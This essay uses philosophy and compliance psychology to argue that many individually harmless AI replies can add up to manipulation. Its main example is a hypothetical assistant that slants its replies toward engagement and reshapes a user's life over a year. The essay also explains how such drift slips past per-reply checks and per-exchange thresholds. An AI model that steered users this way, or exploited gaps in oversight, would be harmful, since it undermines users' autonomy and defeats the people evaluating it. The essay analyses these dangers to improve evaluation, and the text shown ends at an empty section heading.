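# Can many harmless influences add up to manipulation? Why guarantees for single exchanges fail over time and across users

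## What it would mean for small influences to add up to manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works around a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers have mostly studied it in dealings between two people, such as a lie, a guilt trip, or a salesman playing on a buyer's pride. But one AI system may talk to the same person thousands of times, or to millions of people at once, while developers often test it on one reply or one short conversation. A system might pass every such test and still, over the long run, change people in ways that look like manipulation.

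Suppose Ruth uses a general-purpose assistant about three times a day, for things like recipes, a difficult manager, and a quarrel with her sister. A reviewer who read any one reply would find nothing wrong with it, because the facts are right, the tone is kind, and the advice is what a sensible friend might give. But when several true and useful things could go into a reply, the assistant slightly favours those that have made Ruth write back, and she writes back most when a reply touches on how little other people appreciate her. After a year and about 1,100 replies, she has left her job, rarely rings her sister, and decides little without asking the assistant first. She can give reasons for these changes, and all of them appear in the log of her conversations with the assistant.

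The change alone does not prove that anything went wrong, since a year of good advice could also end in a new job and a cooler relationship with a sister. Telling the two cases apart requires an account of manipulation, and existing accounts disagree about whether to look at what the influencer does, what the influencer intends, or what happens to the person.

### What makes an influence manipulative

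According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), most theories treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and some philosophers doubt it can be defined. Three accounts matter most for Ruth.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The definition therefore depends on the manipulator's act and intention, and also on the target's awareness, since strictly speaking the manipulator succeeds only if the target stays unaware.

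On this account, an influence can be hidden as a whole even when every part of it is visible. Ruth sees each reply in full and can ask herself why it moved her. But she could detect the lean in how replies are selected only by comparing hundreds of them with the replies the assistant could have given instead, and she has no practical way to do that. The intention is harder to find, because the developers may only have wanted people to come back.

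Not everyone accepts that manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, gives the case of Zaire, an expert in online advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, she knows exactly how the targeting works and why the advertisers do it, and she begins to waver all the same. Klenk holds that the advertisers manipulate her in plain view. On his definition an influencer acts manipulatively when two things are true: the influencer aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and the influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the person whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it. What counts is the aim and the disregard. Whether the attempt works, or whether the target sees through it, makes no difference, and Klenk leaves it to a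 separate theory to explain what it is to have been manipulated. (He has since renamed the account: Klenk, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, prefers "indifference" to "carelessness", because the older word made readers think of lazy people rather than schemers.)

Klenk's test for a concrete case is counterfactual. If the designers of a meditation app would have chosen its reminders even if the reminders had shown users no reason to meditate, the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's own sentence about this example calls them manipulative if the designers would not have chosen them, which looks like a slip, since his definition requires the opposite.) By the same test, if Ruth's assistant would have favoured the same remarks whether or not they showed her any reasons, then every reply that the habit shaped was manipulative, from the first day on. This leaves almost no room for a manipulative whole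 made of parts that are not manipulative. The reviewer missed the manipulation because the disregard for reasons lies in how the system picks its replies and can't be seen in the text of a reply. For the whole to be manipulative when no single exchange is, someone would have to care about reasons in each reply but not in the sequence. That could happen if one team checks that every answer gives honest reasons, while another sets a target for how many users return each month and does not ask how the system meets it.

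Robert Noggle explains manipulation in terms of mistakes. In his 1996 version, norms apply to people's beliefs, desires and emotions (a belief should be true and relevant, a fear should fit the danger), and a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* widens this to any attempt to get someone to make a mistake, so that it also covers people who give in to pressure against their own better judgement. Both versions make manipulation depend on the influencer's intention. The 1996 version also uses the influencer's own norms, so someone who sincerely spreads a false and ugly belief does not manipulate. Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) challenges this with an imaginary egoist, Egon, who sincerely thinks that other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. On this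 view, Egon can lie to people and bully them without manipulating anyone, which is hard to believe.

The difficulty is worse with an assistant, because it is unclear whether the system has any view of how Ruth ideally ought to feel, and without one there is no standard for judging its attempts. Some philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard instead and ask whether the induced belief or feeling really is faulty. This standard takes the effect into account, so a series of replies can be judged differently from each reply in it. If one reply leaves Ruth's sense of grievance a thousandth stronger than the facts warrant, most people would not call the result a mistake, but they may well call it one after a thousand such replies.

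Some everyday manipulation exists only as a pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "a program of continually nagging" as an example, and a single request is not nagging. The same entry reports Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulators can wear down a person's self-control until that person forms intentions that do not reflect their considered values. It also describes Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation is a cluster of features, several of which come in degrees, with no sharp border between manipulative and innocent influence. If Cohen is right, calling a reply "not manipulative" can only mean that it falls below a line somebody drew, and the reply may still be manipulative to some degree.

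Another problem is whether manipulation requires intention. An algorithm that tests many versions of an interface and keeps whichever ones most increase purchases or time spent may settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One can drop the requirement of intention, keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates, use "manipulation" in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, summarise another proposal, by Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, that manipulation driven by the pursuit of engagement is closer to collective action, which no individual's intentions explain.

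We can ask how influence accumulates without settling these disputes. As a broad working definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, or that is exerted without regard for whether it gives the person good reasons. The first part of the definition lets us judge influence by its effects, and the second by how the influencer goes about it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division in experiments, separating process harm, the damage done by an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt changes a belief or an action in a way that harms the person. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, the researchers counted the manipulative cues in a Google model's replies about public policy, finance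 and health, and measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved. The number of cues did not consistently predict the size of the movement, so finding few cues is not reliable evidence that the effect was small. The conversations had a minimum of five turns, so the studies don't show how influence builds up over a year. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also uses *belief shift*, the change in how strongly someone holds a view, as its measure, but it defines AI manipulation more narrowly, as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

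### Guarantees for one exchange, and what happens when exchanges combine

An exchange is one message and its reply, or one recommendation and the user's response to it. A trajectory is the whole sequence of exchanges between one person and one system. A single-exchange guarantee is a proof, test or rule which shows that each exchange, on its own, is not manipulative, or that its influence stays below a set limit. The reviewer who reads Ruth's replies one by one provides such a guarantee. So would an experiment showing that no reply of a certain type influences people by more than a small amount.

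Composition means combining many exchanges or many users. A property composes if it holds of the whole whenever it holds of every part. For example, "contains no false sentence" composes, because a log has no false sentences if none of its replies do. "Takes less than a minute to read" does not compose, because many short replies can make a long log. Most of the trouble with single-exchange guarantees comes from assuming that "is not manipulative" composes, when it may not. Privacy researchers have theorems that state exactly how much protection remains when many small disclosures combine, but a similar result for manipulation would have to be proved.

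The effects of exchanges can combine over time within one person. Ruth carries any effect of the January replies into February, so the combined influence depends on how long each effect lasts and whether it alters later exchanges. The horizon is the number of exchanges, or the length of time, over which one counts the influence. A guarantee that holds at a horizon of five exchanges may fail at a thousand.

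Influences can also add up across people without accumulating in any one person. If one message raises each person's chance of voting for a candidate by 0.001, the change in any one voter is too small to notice, but across ten million voters the candidate can expect about 10,000 extra votes. Some philosophers also argue that a group can be manipulated in a way that does not reduce to the manipulation of its members. Akbulut and colleagues give a related reason for studying mild harms, which is that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to a society.

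The two kinds of total can also differ in value. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) points out that a model that nudges someone away from a considered personal choice may do good across a population and still be paternalistic towards that person, and that the reverse can also happen. A guarantee about trajectories therefore does not settle what happens to a population, and a reassuring population average can hide a few people whom the system has changed greatly.

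### Fading, adding and amplifying

The total effect of a trajectory depends on what happens to each small effect afterwards. In an illustration with invented numbers, every exchange pushes a person by 0.001 in the same direction, on a scale where 1 counts as significant influence. $E_n$ is the accumulated effect after $n$ exchanges, with $E_0 = 0$.

If 5% of the accumulated effect fades at each step, then

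$$E_{n+1} = 0.95\,E_n + 0.001$$

and the total never exceeds 0.02, because at that level the 5% that fades is exactly as large as the new push. If nothing fades,

$$E_{n+1} = E_n + 0.001$$

and the total reaches 0.5 after 500 exchanges and 1 after 1,000. Now add feedback, the case in which the effect of one exchange changes what the system does in the next. Ruth's assistant is an example: the more aggrieved she feels, the more eagerly she answers remarks about her grievances, and the more often the assistant makes them. If feedback adds 1% of the accumulated effect at each step,

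$$E_{n+1} = 1.01\,E_n + 0.001$$

and the total passes 1 after about 241 exchanges and reaches about 14.4 after 500.

| Exchanges | Fading | Adding | Amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| 241 | 0.020 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 14.4 |

After ten exchanges the three columns are nearly the same, so an experimenter with noisy data from human subjects would have little hope of telling them apart in a conversation of that length. Testing a single reply on each of many new users would not help either, because the first exchange moves a person by 0.001 in all three cases. The conclusion that no reply ever moves anyone by more than 0.001 would be true under fading and adding, but under amplifying it would be true only of the first exchange. The 241st exchange there moves the person by about 0.011, and the 500th by about 0.14.

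Fading alone does not guarantee safety either. The total levels off at the push divided by the share that fades. With the same push and a loss of 0.05% per exchange, that ceiling is 2, and the total passes 1 after 1,386 exchanges. Effects presumably fade with time rather than with the number of messages. If 5% fades each day, the total levels off at 0.4 for a user who has 20 exchanges a day and at 2 for one who has 100, even though the replies are the same.

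The model assumes that all the pushes point the same way. If each were equally likely to go in either direction and none faded, a thousand of them would typically leave the person only about 0.03 from where they started. The model also lets the amplifying case grow without limit, which no real opinion does. And, apart from feedback, it makes every push the same size. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in multi-turn conversations, gives some reason to doubt that, because the strongest harmful effects came mainly from rare combinations of tactics, while the common combinations had relatively little impact. Where that holds, a few bad exchanges could matter more than all the mild ones combined, and a good check on single replies would catch much of the harm.

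Determining which of the three recurrences a real case resembles requires measuring how much of a shift is left after a month without contact, how far the hundredth exchange moves someone compared with the first, and whether the system pushes harder once the person has begun to move. A test of single replies does not include these measurements.

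## The self-torturer and the harmless torturers: when no single step matters

The reviewer who reads Ruth's replies one at a time approves each of them because each changes so little. Philosophers were arguing about this kind of reasoning long before chatbots. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), an essay by Warren Quinn that first appeared in 1990, describes a medical device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that the wearer cannot feel the difference. Quinn's self-torturer is a man who agrees to wear it. At the start of each week he may try out any settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He may then leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting, and he gets $10,000 each time he turns it up. He may never turn it down.

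In the first week he compares settings 0 and 1, feels no difference, and turns the dial because he would be $10,000 richer at 1. The same reasoning applies every week for about nineteen years. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart, and he eventually reaches ones that are extremely painful. At setting 1,000, as White (2017) points out, he has $10,000,000 and would gladly return all of it to be back at 0. None of this surprises him, because he was free to try the high settings at the beginning.

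His preferences break a rule that many economists and philosophers treat as a minimum for rational choice. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, so by transitivity he should prefer 1,000 to 0. In fact he prefers 0. If $u(n)$ is a number for how much he values being at setting $n$ with the money he has by then, his preferences require

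$$u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < \dots < u(1000) < u(0)$$

and no numbers can satisfy that.

Quinn thought the standard theory of rational choice would tell the man to keep turning the dial. Voorhoeve and Binmore point out in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that a standard theorist would instead call his preferences irrational and advise him to change them. But it is hard to say which preference he should change, because, as Tenenbaum and Raffman note in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, most people want more money and most would refuse any sum for a life of agony. Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position in some part of our lives. His examples, reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), are one more bite of food, one more puff of a cigarette and one more idle moment.

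Ruth's case has much the same structure. Each reply brings her a benefit she can see, such as a good answer about her manager, and a shift in outlook too small to notice. But the self-torturer has a dial to look at, and his pain is assumed never to fade, while the effects of influence may. His preferences also stay the same, so we can ask him at setting 1,000 whether he wants to go back. If we ask Ruth after a year, she may say no because the year changed what she wants.

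### The same steps spread over many people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a case where the small steps come from many people instead of many moments. In the Bad Old Days, each torturer inflicted severe pain on one victim. Now a thousand torturers each press a button, and each press turns the switch once on a thousand instruments, one for each victim. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Sanchez (2014), in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*, quotes the passage and says it fits a great many situations. Bloom and Jordan, in *The New York Times* (2018), apply it to shaming on social media, where one nasty comment may hardly hurt but several hundred may crush the person who receives them.

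Each torturer could plead that his own press made no difference. This plea assumes that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects if those effects are imperceptible, a principle that Shrader-Frechette (1987) quotes from Parfit's list of mistakes in moral mathematics. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, sets out two explanations Parfit gives of why the torturers act wrongly. If a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, each torturer harms a thousand people a little. If it cannot, the torturers act wrongly because together they impose great suffering, even if none of them causes any individually.

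McMahan also discusses Parfit's Single Torturer, who presses one button and gives an imperceptible shock to each of a thousand people. That case is closer to one company with many users. There are no other torturers, so if pressing the button is wrong, it must be wrong because of what that act does by itself.

The harmless torturers raise a difficulty that the self-torturer doesn't. Suppose a person uses an assistant, a news feed and a shopping site, and each pushes the person slightly in the same direction. Someone who checks the person's whole history with any one of them may find only a small effect, even if their combined effect is large.

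### A rule that ignores small influences

Suppose a company forbids any exchange that changes a user's confidence in a claim by one percentage point or more, and ignores smaller shifts. Its assistant raises a user's confidence in some false claim by half a point per exchange, and none of the shift fades. The user starts out 10% confident and is 20% confident after 20 exchanges, 60% after 100, and 90% after 160. At Ruth's rate of three exchanges a day, this takes less than two months. Every exchange complies with the policy, however many there are, because the policy limits the change in each exchange and not the total change since the first day. With the 5% fading from the earlier illustration, the total shift would level off at 10 points, which is still ten times the policy's limit.

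The policy is an example of what psychologists and economists call similarity-based decision-making. When two options differ on two dimensions and are nearly equal on one of them, people often ignore that dimension and decide by the other. Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky to show how this produces a cycle. In it, an employer compares three job applicants and treats two scores as similar if they differ by no more than one unit.

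| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

The employer picks x over y because their intelligence scores are similar and x has more experience. The employer picks y over z for the same reason. But x and z are not similar on either score, so the employer compares them on intelligence, the dimension that matters most, and picks z. The employer therefore prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A reviewer who applies the company's policy treats drift and usefulness in the same way. The drift between one exchange and the next always counts as "similar", so the reviewer judges by the usefulness of the reply, but drift would matter most if the reviewer compared the user's first day with the last.

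### Some steps must make a difference

One reply to Quinn is that his device is impossible. Voorhoeve and Binmore point out that if the man feels no discomfort at setting 0, and adjacent settings always feel the same as he goes up the dial, then he feels no discomfort at setting 1, or at 2, or at 1,000. But he is in agony at 1,000, so at least one step must change how he feels. This doesn't require him to have unlimited powers of discrimination. Even a meter that shows only whole kilovolts will change from 0 to 1 at some moment if we raise the voltage slowly enough.

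The device seems possible partly because "feels the same" can mean several things. Voorhoeve and Binmore imagine someone who reports "very great pain" 49% of the time at setting 750 and 51% of the time at setting 751 if she comes to each straight from 0, but half the time at both if she switches back and forth between them. Someone who compared only these two settings with each other would find no difference.

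Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's argument goes wrong. As Tenenbaum and Raffman report their proposal, the self-torturer should spend a trial period describing his pain many times at each setting, and then count how often he used each description. These counts must differ between some adjacent settings. For example, he might say "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next. He should treat that as evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more, and at some point the extra expected pain will no longer be worth $10,000.

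Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels now, and that the words he would use at other times don't show that he feels any different at this moment. They also think the puzzle remains even if every step hurts slightly more, since it still seems reasonable to take a large sum for a slight increase in pain. Arntzenius and McCarthy's view also implies that any step that is a bad bargain within the series is a bad bargain for someone who will only ever face that one choice, which is hard to accept.

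The same dispute arises about small benefits. In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett considers a case where ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men, and defends the view that even a tiny contribution can relieve suffering. In support of that view, suppose 1,001 people wear Quinn's device, one at each setting. Everyone goes up by one setting, except the person at 1,000, whom we set to 0. If no single step makes anyone's pain worse, we have freed one person from agony without harming anyone else. But there is still exactly one person at each setting, so the total suffering should be the same as before. Some of the steps must therefore have increased someone's pain. In *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson strengthen Barnett's own argument, then suggest how someone who thinks a single drop of water makes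 no difference could resist it.

I find the basic point hard to escape, because a large total change can't consist entirely of zeros.

For the company's policy, it means that half-point steps are real changes and the limit is too high. Lowering the limit would slow the change in a user's confidence but not prevent it. If the company cuts the limit to a tenth of a point and the assistant moves the user by half of that each time, going from 10% to 90% takes 1,600 exchanges instead of 160. To keep the total below one point over Ruth's 1,100 exchanges, each step would have to stay below about 0.0009 points. Suppose users' confidence varies with a standard deviation of 25 points, and a tester compares users who get a certain reply with users who don't. At the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), the tester would need about 12 billion people in each group to detect an effect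 that small. Tests of single replies therefore can't support a limit that low. It would have to be derived from a cap on total influence, like the caps privacy researchers use for disclosures.

### Counting expected effects

Kagan (2011) approaches the problem through chance, since many cases in which one person seems to make no difference contain a trigger. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (Chappell, 2011) gives the example of a shop that orders another $N$ chickens after every $N$ sales. Buying one chicken probably changes nothing, but it has a $1/N$ chance of setting off an order, so the expected effect is $1/N \times N$, or one chicken.

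Kagan thinks that supposedly imperceptible harms work the same way, because a victim would have to notice some of the thousand presses. Suppose each victim notices ten of them, and each of those ten adds a tenth of the full pain. A torturer who doesn't know which presses they are has a 1% chance of causing a tenth of the pain, so on average he causes each victim a thousandth of the full pain. Across a thousand victims, that adds up to the full pain of one person, which is what each torturer inflicted in the Bad Old Days.

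Nefsky, who calls the general difficulty the Problem of Collective Harm, replied to Kagan that there need not be any such trigger. Pain may worsen the way a man goes bald, with no single hair making the difference, and then there may be no decisive moment at which a torturer could press. Gunnemyr adds that even if there are thresholds, a victim may be unable to perceive when someone crosses one, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that only perceptible differences matter. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, criticizes the use of expected effects more generally, partly because the average can mislead. If a supplier keeps large reserves, a shopper may have good reason to think that the next order is far off, and the chance of triggering it is then much smaller than $1/N$.

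Chappell returns to the problem in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) with a version in which each torturer also gains something. If the gain outweighs the extra pain, the whole series is worth it too, and if it doesn't, the individual press was already wrong. The same reasoning applies to the self-torturer. If the total harm of a thousand steps outweighs the benefit of $10,000,000 to him, the average harm per step outweighs the average benefit of $10,000, so at least one step must do him more harm than good. The argument assumes that we can add up harms in this way, and it doesn't identify which step is the bad one.

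If the company adopted this answer, it would no longer allow small shifts without justification. It would weigh each reply's expected harm, however slight, against its expected benefit. Ruth's assistant would then have to justify its lean towards grievance, since the lean carries some expected harm and a different true remark might have been as useful without it. The company could do this without finding the reply that made her resign, but it would have to estimate how the effects of replies combine, because an early push does more harm if later exchanges amplify it.

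### Judging the whole series

Quinn accepted the man's preferences but argued that he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though he would prefer one more step when he gets there. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a similar view, arguing that if the man planned to stop at 25, he should expect that abandoning the plan would take him all the way to the end, and that he would regret it.

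Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational man has no reason to expect this. If he planned to stop at 25 and stops at 26, he is richer and can't tell his pain from the pain he planned on, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. They suggest that he has two vague projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. Writing a book is also a vague project. No particular minute of work is necessary to finish the book, but a writer who always reads one more newspaper article will never finish it. Rationality requires that the man's choices, taken together, serve both projects acceptably. He has to stop somewhere sensible, but there is no particular setting at which he must stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman use the term "top-down irrationality" for cases in which a pattern of actions is irrational although none of the actions is.

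They also distinguish a single choice from a series. They imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain and is offered $100,000 for one injection that will make it undetectably worse. He should probably accept, even if he would be foolish to accept a thousand such offers. So a check on one exchange can be correct without showing whether the series is acceptable. Their amnesiac self-torturer forgets every previous step and has no reason to expect another. He ends up in agony, but each of his decisions seems reasonable given what he knew. A reviewer who sees each reply without the log similarly lacks the information to judge the series.

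Quinn's puzzle may be just a version of the ancient sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. The sorites starts from the claims that one grain of sand is not a heap and that adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, which together imply that no amount of sand is a heap. Quinn's puzzle has a similar premise, that one more setting never turns a bearable pain into an unbearable one. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman fail to show that the puzzle is more than a sorites paradox. If he is right, it gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice, and we should look for a solution in the theory of vague words.

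But the self-torturer has to act, while someone puzzled by heaps can leave the question open. Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a version that doesn't depend on vagueness. Suppose each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing cancer. The trade-off is then the same for every cigarette, so a smoker who accepts it once seems to have the same reason to accept it every time, although the risks add up to near certainty. The same could be true of exchanges. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something seriously harmful, Ruth's 1,100 exchanges would together carry a risk of about 10%, though no exchange would be worse than any other.

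If the company judged the series, it would compare Ruth now with Ruth at the start and ask whether the whole pattern of replies was acceptable. That would catch the half-point steps. But the company would still have no precise point at which to intervene, as Tenenbaum and Raffman's account leads us to expect, so any exact line would be partly arbitrary. Blaming a single reply for belonging to a bad series is also difficult. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that participation in a harmful group can't be the core of the explanation. On her view, we first need to explain how the individual act can matter as a means to the outcome, and other moral considerations can build on that.

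### The case for ignoring small influences

There are good reasons to use a rule with a threshold. Friends influence each other all the time, through what they bring up, what they laugh at and what they leave out. A teacher who is visibly bored by one topic and excited by another probably changes what some pupils go on to study. An advertisement for soup makes some people slightly more likely to buy soup without giving them much of a reason. Without a threshold, ordinary life would fail a test for manipulation, and so would any assistant that was pleasant to talk to. With a threshold, developers also know what they have to measure.

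Voorhoeve and Binmore think people should revise the preferences that similarity-based reasoning produces, but they say people reason this way because it saves effort and rarely does much damage, since most environments are not set up to exploit it. In *Thought experiment 11*, Edmonds (2025) asks what harm one secret walk across a fine lawn would do. It would do practically none, as long as few people take such walks.

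That defence is weaker for a system that learns from its users' responses. If developers train an assistant to bring people back and reject any reply that shifts a user by more than a point, training will favour replies that bring people back through smaller shifts, even if nobody planned it. The assistant's small influences will then tend to point the same way, while a friend's remarks mostly don't. A friend who noticed that Ruth had stopped ringing her sister might well mention it, too. So a threshold is a reasonable way to decide which single replies deserve a closer look, but it does not justify ignoring replies below it when the same system sends a thousand of them to the same person.

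## Foot-in-the-door: small requests that lead to large ones

Quinn's self-torturer is hypothetical, but psychologists have been testing since the 1960s whether a small step makes real people more willing to take a larger one. The best-known method is the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request that most people will grant and later makes a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced it in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966) with two experiments in Palo Alto, California.

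In the first experiment, a man telephoned housewives, said he was from a consumers' group and asked eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again and asked whether five or six men could spend about two hours in the house, going through the cupboards to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 52.8% said yes, against 22.2% of women who heard only the big request. Two more groups helped show which part of the first call mattered. In one, the caller asked women to take part in the survey but didn't go on to the questions, and 33.3% later agreed to the visit. In the other, he only described his organisation, and 27.8% agreed. Each group had 36 women.

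In the second experiment, researchers went door to door and asked people either to display a small sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person, apparently from a different organisation, asked them to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. A photograph showed the sign hiding much of a house.

| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
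|---|---|
| Small sign, safe driving | 76.0% of 25 |
| Petition, safe driving | 47.8% of 23 |
| Small sign, keeping California beautiful | 47.6% of 21 |
| Petition, keeping California beautiful | 47.4% of 19 |
| None | 16.7% of 24 |

Unsurprisingly, people with a small road-safety sign accepted a big one. But people who had only been asked by a stranger to sign a petition about the beauty of California also agreed to the big sign nearly three times as often as people who hadn't been visited before. Loyalty to the first visitor or to the cause can't explain that. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a request may come to see themselves as the sort of person who helps.

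As Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* notes, the researchers counted everyone they had approached, including those who refused the first request. If they had left those people out, they would have compared an unusually helpful group with an ordinary one. But the groups were small, and the researchers recorded only whether people said yes.

### How large the effect is

Later results were weaker. Beaman and colleagues (1983) pooled many studies in a meta-analysis and found a small average effect. Nearly half the studies had found no effect or one in the wrong direction. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between using the technique and getting a yes at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half of all the people in a study agree, that means roughly 58% agree after a small first request and 42% agree without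 one. The famous results are far above the average, with correlations of about 0.32 for the soap survey and 0.59 for the pair of road-safety signs.

Results also vary widely around the average. Tybout, Sternthal and Calder (1983), in *Information availability as a determinant of multiple request effectiveness*, observe that several requests in a row can raise compliance, lower it or leave it unchanged. Burger's review *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999) concludes that the technique works better when people actually carry out the first request, when the requester tells them how helpful they are, and when the second request continues the first. It works badly when people learn that few others comply.

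Timing also matters, at least when the same person makes both requests. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, had the second request come either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or a new one. Three of the four combinations raised compliance above that of a control group who heard only the large request. The exception was the same person asking again immediately, which backfired. A chatbot test confined to one conversation would use that combination, while a user who comes back every few days meets the same requester after a delay, so the test could miss the effect.

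Researchers agree less about whether the topic of the request matters. Dillard and colleagues concluded that the technique needs a prosocial topic, such as a charity appeal. A later experiment, *Prosocialness and sequential request compliance techniques*, found that prosocial requests got different rates of agreement from other requests, but that the topic made no detectable difference to how the technique worked. The question matters for commercial systems because their requests are mostly not on behalf of charities.

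### Why a first yes might help

Freedman and Fraser's suggestion resembles self-perception theory, which holds that people infer what they are like partly from what they have done. Someone who answers a survey concludes that they are helpful and acts accordingly when the next request comes. A second explanation is consistency. People dislike contradicting themselves, and refusing the second request would seem to contradict granting the first. A third is commitment, the idea that agreeing freely binds a person to a course of action or to whoever asked.

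These explanations overlap, but some experiments help to separate them. In *To comply or not comply*, researchers telephoned 30 people with 8 questions, which nearly anyone would answer, and 32 others with 50, which nearly everyone would refuse to answer. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30. Compared with people who had received no earlier call, those who had said yes complied more and those who had said no complied less. Self-perception explains both results, because people also draw conclusions about themselves from refusing. Commitment to the requester can't explain them, since the requester had changed.

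Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works when people aren't paid or otherwise rewarded for the first favour. This also fits the self-perception explanation, because someone who helped for money has less reason to conclude that they are helpful. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked students to sign a letter encouraging aid for the homeless, then telephoned a few days later about a food drive. Only students with a clear and stable picture of themselves showed the usual effect.

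Yet Dillard and colleagues judged the self-perception account flawed, and Burger argues in a review that a first request sets off several processes, some of which make people less likely to agree to the next one. People may, for example, resent a requester who keeps asking, or feel that they have done their share. That would explain why so many experiments find no effect. It also makes the effect of a third or tenth request hard to predict, since resentment and helpfulness may grow at different rates.

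Dillard and colleagues found no relation between the technique's success and the time between the two requests, and Freedman and Fraser's effect was still there after two weeks. In terms of the earlier recurrences, these results favour accumulation because they are some evidence against rapid fading, at least over the delays researchers have tried. They don't show whether a second small request adds to the effect of the first.

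### Starting with the large request

A sequence of requests can raise compliance without starting small. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (1975), Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues asked students to work unpaid at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked whether they would take a group of young people to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with about 17% of students who heard only the zoo request. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique.

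Cialdini and colleagues explained it by reciprocity. The requester appears to make a concession by asking for less, so the other person feels obliged to make one in return. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment 45 years later. Their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, reports that they asked 410 people on the University of Cologne campus the same questions and got almost the same pattern.

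The door-in-the-face technique looks weaker when people have to act on what they agreed to. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis of the first 35 years of research, found a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and agreeing to the request, over 78 comparisons. Over 39 comparisons, the correlation with doing what was asked was 0.052, which could be due to chance. A University at Buffalo release (2012) gives the example of people who agree to donate and then don't.

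Dillard and colleagues found an average effect of 0.15 for door-in-the-face, close to the 0.17 for foot-in-the-door. The two sequences run in opposite directions but work about equally well on average, which weakens the claim that gradual increase is itself what persuades. The effect seems to depend on what the first request leads people to think about themselves or the person asking. That also explains why a refusal can either help or hurt the next request. A student who has just refused Cialdini's colleague may feel they owe that colleague something, but someone who refused a 50-question survey owes nothing to the next organisation that calls.

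The two techniques differ in how long their effects last, though. Door-in-the-face worked only when the second request followed quickly, as one would expect if feelings of obligation soon pass. It also doesn't naturally compound, because the requests get smaller. A series of concessions can bring someone to accept the request the other person wanted all along, but it doesn't move them further each time.

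### Raising the price after agreement

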